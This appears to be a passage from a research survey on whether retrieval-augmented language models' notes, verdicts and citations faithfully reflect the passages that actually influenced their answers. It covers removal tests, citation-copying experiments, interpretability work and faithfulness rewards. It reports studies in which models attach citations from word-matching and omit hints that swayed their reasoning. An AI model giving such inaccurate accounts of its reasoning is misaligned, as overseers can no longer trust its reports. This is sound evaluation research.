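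Two studies of reinforcement learning with retrieved passages suggest that writing more does not by itself improve answers. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2025) trains 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to search and reason, and their responses became shorter over training while their answers became more accurate. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains models to write a rationale and then extract evidence. Its 7-billion-parameter model also wrote steadily less as its answers improved, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output shortened sharply and then slowly lengthened. The paper's explanation is that too much reasoning confuses the answer and too little leaves out clues.

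These results suggest that writing more isn't always better. They don't show whether judgments help, because the models always wrote something, and even a short explanation may be enough to provide the benefit of explaining.

The *LODESTAR* experiments, which match the answering model, prompt and pool of passages, show that a method can raise scores without being good at avoiding misleading passages. Two judge models labeled 28.9% of the retrieved passages as misleading. Choosing the answer with the lowest entropy raised average F1 to 0.515, from 0.477 for the top search result. But Hsu and colleagues found that this rule chose a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than random choice. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered this to 26.0%. Training on judgments could likewise raise scores without improving how the model handles distractors, so a good test should count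 how often the model adopts the distractor's answer.

### A fair comparison

No published experiment on retrieved passages seems to match examples, length and scoring all at once. One that did would start from a single model and give it the same questions, passages and final answers in every condition. The text before the answer would begin with the same short explanation, followed by a block of fixed length:

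- In the true condition, the block contains correct judgments: passage 1 is useful because it dates the road bridge, and passage 2 is not because it describes the railway bridge.
- In the shuffled condition, it contains the same judgments with the passage numbers reassigned at random. The order has to be random, because a consistent reversal would tell the model just as much as the truth. With five passages, the judgment "useful" then lands on the one useful passage a fifth of the time.
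- In the absent condition, it contains facts about the passages' format, such as how many sentences each one has.

A fourth model would train on bare answers. If *T*, *S*, *A* and *B* are the accuracies of the true, shuffled, absent and bare-answer models, the total gain splits into

T − B = (T − A) + (A − B)

*T* − *A* is the gain from the judgments, and *A* − *B* is the gain from the rest of the text. The shuffled model tests whether the judgments need to be correct. If *S* is close to *T*, the model gained from the form of the judgments rather than their content. If *S* is below *A*, the wrong judgments hurt performance, as the templates may have done on PopQA.

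The bare-answer model is trained on far fewer target tokens per question, so a second version should be trained with extra passes over the data. Every model should be tested on both clean and noisy passages, because only the increase in *T* − *A* from clean to noisy passages measures noise robustness. Each model should also be tested once without writing anything before its answer, as in hybrid training, to separate the effect of training from the effect of writing at answer time. The scorer should be given only the final answer.

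The test would need to be larger than the ones in the ablations. If two models differ in correctness on a share *d* of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√(d / n)

If *d* is 20%, which is a guess, the standard error on PopQA's 1,399 questions is 1.2 points. Hiding the passages from InstructRAG's writer had an effect of 1.7 points. A test would need about 3,600 questions, roughly the size of the Natural Questions test, for a 1.5-point difference to be two standard errors from zero. Each condition also needs several runs, because training varies from run to run. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter models on four H100 graphics processors, so a university group could run an experiment of this kind.

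## Whether the judgments report the evidence the model used

A reader can check whether a note is accurate by reading the passage it describes. Checking whether the note is faithful requires an experiment, because the text looks the same whether the model took "1964" from passage 1 or already knew it. The usual method is to remove the passage, run the model again and compare the answers.

### Removing a passage and comparing the answers

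Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define a passage's influence as the difference its removal makes to the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. If *d* stands for all the passages and *d*∖*d*ᵢ for the same set without passage *i*, then

influence(dᵢ) = Σ p(y | x, d) · ln [ p(y | x, d) / p(y | x, d∖dᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over the possible outputs *y*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if removing the passage changes no probability, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

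Suppose that with all three bridge passages in its input, the model gives 1964 a probability of 0.70, 1890 a probability of 0.25 and everything else 0.05. Without passage 2, the figures are 0.92, 0.03 and 0.05. The influence of passage 2 is then 0.34, even though 1964 is the most likely answer both times. (The numbers are invented.)

Many systems don't give access to these probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi built one such system, so they compare texts instead, using a score weighted 80% on changes in the answer's words and 20% on changes in its citations. If the text changes, the passage very probably had some influence, but a passage can also shift the probabilities without changing the text, as passage 2 does in this example.

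Crossing influence with the model's verdict gives four cases:

| Verdict | Removing the passage changes the answer | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Called relevant | The note says passage 1 gives the date. Without passage 1, the model answers "unknown". | The note says passage 1 gives the date. Without passage 1, the model still answers 1964, from memory. |
| Called irrelevant | The note dismisses passage 2 as being about the railway bridge, but the model answers 1890. Without passage 2, it answers 1964. | The note dismisses the cheddar passage, and the answer is 1964 with or without it. |

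The verdict matches the passage's influence in the top left and bottom right cells. The bottom left is the most harmful mismatch, because a reader who follows the note will disregard the passage that caused the error. The top right matters less to someone who only wants the date, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how much the answer depends on the source.

Strictly speaking, "irrelevant" describes only the passage. A passage dismissed as irrelevant can even help the model, for example by showing that there are two bridges. But readers will naturally take "irrelevant" to mean that the model set the passage aside, and the removal test checks whether it did.

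Faizan and Alharthi sort passages into the same four cells, with citations in place of verdicts. Their worked example asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One of the cited passages had only weak influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones shifted the output. They didn't run the removal test across their 7,405 questions, because it takes about eleven runs per question with ten passages, so there is no overall rate. They also count a passage as influential if its score is at or above the question's median, so roughly half the passages qualify almost regardless of what the model does.

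### What can make the test misleading

Removing any passage shortens the input and moves the remaining passages, which could change the answer by itself. A good test therefore also removes a passage that shouldn't matter. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) found that removing the passage under test lowered exact match by 77.6 points on 64 questions. For 59 of these questions, it also tried removing a different passage of similar length that didn't contain the answer. Exact match was then 81.4 points higher than when the tested passage was removed, so the loss came from that particular passage. But all 64 questions were chosen because earlier runs had answered them correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it, so the result doesn't show how common such dependence is.

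Removing passages one at a time can also hide the influence of redundant passages. Suppose a fourth passage also dates the road bridge to 1964. Removing either passage 1 or passage 4 changes nothing, because the other still gives the date. Both appear to have no influence, although the model would fail if both were removed. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that passages retrieved for one question often overlap like this.

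That paper uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ A(S ∪ {dᵢ}) − A(S) ]

Here *S* is the set of passages that come before *d*ᵢ in a given order, and *A* can be any measure of the output, such as whether the answer is correct. Of passages 1 and 4, whichever comes first raises *A* from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of one half. The model has to run on every subset, so the number of runs grows quickly, from 32 for five passages to 1,024 for ten.

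The hardest complication is the model's memory. A model that has memorized 1964 will answer 1964 without passage 1, even if it was reading the date from the passage when the passage was there. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in practice. Its experiment was meant to show that responses written from the highest-scoring documents were closer to the original response than the comparison responses were. Participants had trouble telling which was closer, because the model could answer the questions without any documents.

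Changing the date in the passage, as in the note-editing test described earlier, partly avoids this problem. But a model that sticks to 1964 may have read the passage and rejected the false date, so the result doesn't show that it ignores the passage when the date is right. Researchers can also restrict the test to questions that the model can't answer without passages, but this excludes the questions where an unfaithful note is most likely.

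When a model writes notes, removing a passage measures its total influence, including any influence through the notes. The note-editing test would separate that indirect influence from the direct influence, but the total is enough to check a verdict.

### Seeming relevant and having influence

A verdict on a passage usually depends on how well the passage answers the question, which may not show how much it influences the model. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, measured the difference between the two for a search agent, a model that can search up to four times before it answers. They used Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA.

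For every passage the agent read, they deleted that passage and replayed the rest of the search from that point. They then combined three effects of the deletion: how far the F1 score of the final answer fell, how much worse the results of the next search became, and how many extra turns the agent needed. Separately, they measured how useful the passage looked by itself:

apparent usefulness = F1(reader with the passage) − F1(reader without it)

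where the reader is a model that sees only the question and, at most, that one passage.

Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between apparent usefulness and the effect of deletion was −0.026, which is practically zero. In 35.7% of cases, the passage looked useless to the reader but deleting it made the agent do worse overall. For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A reader couldn't answer the question from that passage, but the agent needed her name for its next search.

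Mukhopadhyay and colleagues themselves advise caution in interpreting the 35.7% figure. Only 3.3% of the passages improved the reader's answer, so nearly every influential passage was bound to look useless. One would expect 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated. They also replaced the reader with two standard search-ranking scores. The correlation was again close to zero, but this check excluded the 59% of observations on which the two scores disagreed.

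Some of the influence may also be noise. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved the final answer and the next search, and its overall effect was close to zero. The experiment had no control deletion like the one in the previous study. Any small change to a search agent's input can send it down a different path, so some passages may count as influential without containing anything the agent needed.

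A model that writes notes could do better than the reader's score, which isn't a written verdict. Chain-of-Note has a type of note for passages that give useful context but not the answer, and a good note on the Lingle passage would be of that type. A model that judged only whether the passage answers the question would dismiss it.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing verdicts. It compares eleven models' own verdicts on whether a passage was relevant with how the passage affected their answers. For an irrelevant passage, a model scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did without any passage, and 0 if its answer changes. The verdicts on irrelevant passages barely predicted whether those passages would change the models' answers, with rank correlations between verdict and score of 0.11 on Natural Questions, 0.04 on a fact-checking set and 0.01 on a set of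 simple synthetic facts.

The answers also changed often. After fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant and conflicting passages, Qwen2.5-32B kept its original answer for only 46% of the irrelevant passages from Natural Questions. These passages were hard cases because they came from the same Wikipedia page as the useful passage. A change isn't always harmful, since the original answer could be wrong.

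The correlation was much stronger, at −0.33 on Natural Questions, for a system that has a separate copy of the model judge relevance and then uses that judgment to correct the answer. This would be expected if a verdict predicts influence mainly when something in the system acts on it, as Self-RAG's ranking program does. However, none of these models was trained to write judgments, and the correlation on the fact-checking set is very uncertain because the set has only about 17 irrelevant passages.

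### Citations attached after the answer

A citation is a short claim about evidence, and researchers have tested the faithfulness of citations more directly than that of reading notes. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited passage is among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected what the model wrote. Ordinary citation scores measure only whether the passage supports the statement.

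They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from passages. Its standard prompt already includes a form of written judgment. The model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and cites its sources.
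2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, typically two to four words long, onto the end of another passage.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence when it is added to an unrelated text, so a model that cites the altered passage seems to be matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63 to 70% of the total.

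The later experiment by Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B and got 14.0% on Natural Questions for retrieved but uncited passages, much lower than the earlier 57%. Part of the difference comes from counting, since Khan and Bhuyan include cases where the phrase didn't reappear. Counting the same way would lower the 57% to roughly 36 to 40%. The rest presumably comes from the models, the prompts and the choice of passages. The control that Khan and Bhuyan added doesn't contribute, because undoing the edit restores the original input, in which the model didn't cite the passage, so the control rate to subtract is zero. The rate also depends on the type of text. On a set built from web pages, the same Qwen model followed the copied phrase only 2.9% of the time.

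In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

This shows that the citation depended on wording, but not where the answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right passage both times and got the source wrong only when writing the citation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading: the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the edit the passage it cited did contain the words. They haven't checked by hand how often that reading applies.

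The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model could answer from memory, then cite the passage that best supports the answer. It would pass every time, even though its citations were unfaithful. So the rate is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The true share could be higher or lower.

### Self-RAG's answers come from its passages

Self-RAG does well on a simpler check, whether its correct answers appear in the retrieved passages. In Asai and colleagues' tests, only 2% were missing, compared with 15 to 20% for the baselines.

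This is good evidence that Self-RAG as a whole stays close to its passages, but it doesn't show that the reflection tokens are faithful. The check looks for a string, so it counts "1964" as coming from the passages even if the date came from the generator's training. It doesn't use the tokens, so it would give the same result even if the model had labelled every useful passage "irrelevant". The ranking program also favors answers that the model labels as supported, so correct answers that no passage mentions are less likely to be chosen, which alone could produce a low figure.

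Self-RAG would be easy to test, because its generator writes each candidate answer from a single passage. A researcher could take a sentence labelled "fully supported", remove its passage and see whether the generator still writes the same sentence. If it does, the label isn't evidence that the generator used the passage.

### Whether models admit to using a hint

Another approach is to put something influential into the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. The experimenter first records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks the question again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

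Anthropic's 2025 study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reached the conclusion in its title. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a larger comparison with twelve reasoning models. Where a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 7,161 of 10,276 cases (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These rates depend on how acknowledgments are identified. The figures above come from a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge, while a separate two-stage procedure gave an average of 82.6%. With the Sonnet judge, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think had a higher acknowledgment rate than the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think, 81.0% against 56.9%. With the two-stage procedure, the smaller model had the higher rate, 80.2% against 71.9%.

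*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the test measures, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still be right about the others. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful either, because a model can repeat the professor's opinion without having relied on it.

The dispute matters less for reading notes, because Chain-of-Note requires a note on every passage, whereas a model writing free-form reasoning can leave the hint out. If passage 2 led the model to answer 1890 but the note describes it as irrelevant, the note is wrong about the passage's role, not just incomplete. InstructRAG's rationales allow the model more freedom to leave passages out. The hint results are only indirect evidence about both notes and rationales, since a hint states an answer outright and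 comes with a claim to authority, while most noisy passages do neither.

### Looking inside the model

Behavioral tests infer use from changes in the output. Researchers can also look for the internal signals that produce a verdict or an answer. The main tool is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, for example one with a relevant passage and one with an irrelevant passage, then copies some of the internal values from the first run into the second. If *L* measures how strongly the model prefers one output over another, the effect of the copied values is

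effect = (L_patched − L_irrelevant) / (L_relevant − L_irrelevant)

An effect of 1 means the copied part alone makes the model behave as if it had the relevant passage, and 0 means the part makes no difference.

*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (Liu, Mao and Wen, 2025) examines how Llama-3.1-8B judges relevance. Liu, Mao and Wen asked the model whether a document answered a query and measured its preference for "yes" over "no". They found that early layers gather information about the query and document, and middle layers combine it with the instructions. In later layers, a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) produce the answer in the required form. Disabling the parts they had identified made the model much worse at judging relevance and ranking documents.

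This work does link an internal signal to a verdict that the model writes. But the model was only asked to judge relevance, so the experiments don't show whether the same signal determines which passage the model relies on when it answers a question.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant text damages an answer. In their running example, putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin", although the added sentence has nothing to do with Germany and suggests no other capital.

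Some of the model's attention heads retrieve text that could answer the question, and these put little attention on the sentence about computers. Part of the lost accuracy came from a different group, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads. When irrelevant text is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it and contribute less support for the right answer. Blocking about ten of them, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks. The model could still mostly use helpful text, because largely different heads retrieve it.

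This suggests how a model could call a passage irrelevant and still let it affect the answer. One part of the model may correctly ignore the text while another part passes its content on. But Kukreja and colleagues measured the effect on answers, not on written verdicts, so the connection to verdicts is a hypothesis. Their irrelevant text also came from unrelated subjects, like the cheddar passage. A distractor that offers a rival answer may harm the model's answer in a different way.

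*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) comes closest to joining the two halves. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B a question and one short document, and told it to cite the document only if it had used it. They then looked for what made the model start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

The signal began with a match between names. If the document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for the capital of Uganda, early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as something the document had also mentioned. Copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other could switch the citation on or off, although the question was the same in both runs. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be decisive if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document. Van Dort and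 Heuss conclude that a citation can come from a shortcut that runs alongside answering.

Adjusting parts of the model also controlled whether it gave citations. A 20% boost to the parts that favor citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening the parts that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. If citations can change this much while answers hardly change, citing and answering are at least partly separate.

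The experiment may overstate the shortcut's usual importance. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. With the two Forth bridges, matching on "Forth" and "Bridge" would favor both passages, so the model would need more than those two words to choose correctly. The main analysis also used only one document and one sentence pattern.

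None of these studies traces the same internal signal to both a model's written verdict on a passage and an answer that uses the passage. A researcher could do this with a model trained to write notes by finding the signal that changes its note on passage 2 from "irrelevant" to "answers the question". The researcher would then change that signal while keeping the original note in the text that the model continues from. If the probability of the answer 1890 rises, the verdict and the answer depend on the same signal. If it stays the same, the note reports a judgment that the answer didn't depend on.

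### Rewards for faithful reasoning

Since rewards for correct answers don't make citations more faithful, several groups have tried rewarding faithfulness directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents VERITAS, a training method for search agents. It divides faithfulness into three links:

- from reasoning to search: whether the agent searches for what its reasoning says it needs
- from retrieved information to reasoning: whether the reasoning draws on what the search returned
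- from reasoning to answer: whether the last piece of reasoning supports the answer

Language models judge the first two, and a textual entailment model also checks the first. The third is evaluated using entailment and by checking whether the answer's wording appears in the reasoning.

A model can answer correctly and still score poorly on these measures. Two versions of Search-R1 had almost the same exact match on Natural Questions, 48.0% and 48.8%, but the judge found that the reasoning properly used the retrieved information in 68.5% of cases for one version and 24.1% for the other. Compared with a similar Search-R1, training with the additional rewards improved the link from retrieved information to reasoning by about 14% and the link from reasoning to answer by about 7.7%. It also raised accuracy.

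Liu and colleagues asked whether training for faithfulness costs accuracy. Their method, CRAFT, rewards a correct answer, the right format and the right list of passages. A judge model adds a reward based on whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed passages, leads to the answer, and makes claims that the cited passages support. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with "faithful" meaning the share of outputs that pass the judge's overall verdict.

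| Training | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, faithful | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, faithful | 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | 2WikiMultiHopQA, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 83.4 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| CRAFT | 53.1 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 96.8 |

Accuracy and faithfulness rose together, including at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion, got almost nothing right before or after training. These results give no sign that rewarding faithfulness lowers accuracy. But CRAFT combines several rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the faithfulness reward, which might lower accuracy a little while the reward for correct answers raises it by more. The model may also have learned to write in a way that suits this particular judge.

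In both methods, "faithful" means that the texts agree with each other. The judge compares the passages, the reasoning and the answer, but has no information about how the model produced the reasoning and answer. A model that answers 1964 from memory and credits passage 1 would pass every check. Training with these rewards can make written judgments more accurate and more consistent with the answer, but it doesn't encourage the model to report what influenced it.

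A reward for reporting the evidence the model used would have to include an intervention. Khan and Bhuyan propose copying a phrase into an uncited passage during training and penalizing the model if its citation moves to that passage. Faizan and Alharthi point to SelfCite, an existing method that removes parts of the context and uses the effect as a reward for citations. The same method could reward notes whenever their verdict on a passage matches the effect of removing it. This would multiply the compute needed for training, since each passage needs another run, and the problems with redundancy and memory would remain.

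### What readers take from the text

Even a text the model relies on may not be a good explanation, because people may misread how its parts are connected. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with school mathematics problems and reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

One study removed sentences from a model's reasoning one at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence. The study then showed people the reasoning and four earlier sentences, and asked them to pick the only one whose removal changed the later sentence's meaning. As a hint, it also showed them how the later sentence would begin without that earlier sentence.

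The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best of them scored 48%. Familiarity with AI, a technical education, and spending more time on a question made no difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, their shared choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants chose correctly 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% with Qwen3-32B's.

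One question shows why the task is hard. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one option was a sentence that stated the distance. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that remark the model planned its next step instead of restating the distance.

The test partly measures whether people can predict small changes in what the model writes next, which isn't what most readers want to know. The model might have reached the same final answer either way. Reading notes are also shorter and more clearly structured than this kind of reasoning, so people may understand them better. But participants agreed with each other far more than chance and were still mostly wrong. Even if several readers find a note's explanation of an answer convincing, that isn't good evidence that the explanation is correct.

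This hardly matters to someone who only wants the date and can check it in passage 1, but it matters more to someone who has to explain a wrong answer or wants to know whether a suspect source affected it. They can test a suspect source by removing it and running the system again, several times if the answers vary, and by removing similar sources together.

A developer can also make the verdicts affect the answer by having a program delete the passages the model called irrelevant before the model writes it. If the model answers in a fresh run, without the original notes, the deleted passages can no longer affect the answer directly. They could still have affected the model's verdicts on the other passages, and the program would delete any useful passage that the model wrongly called irrelevant.
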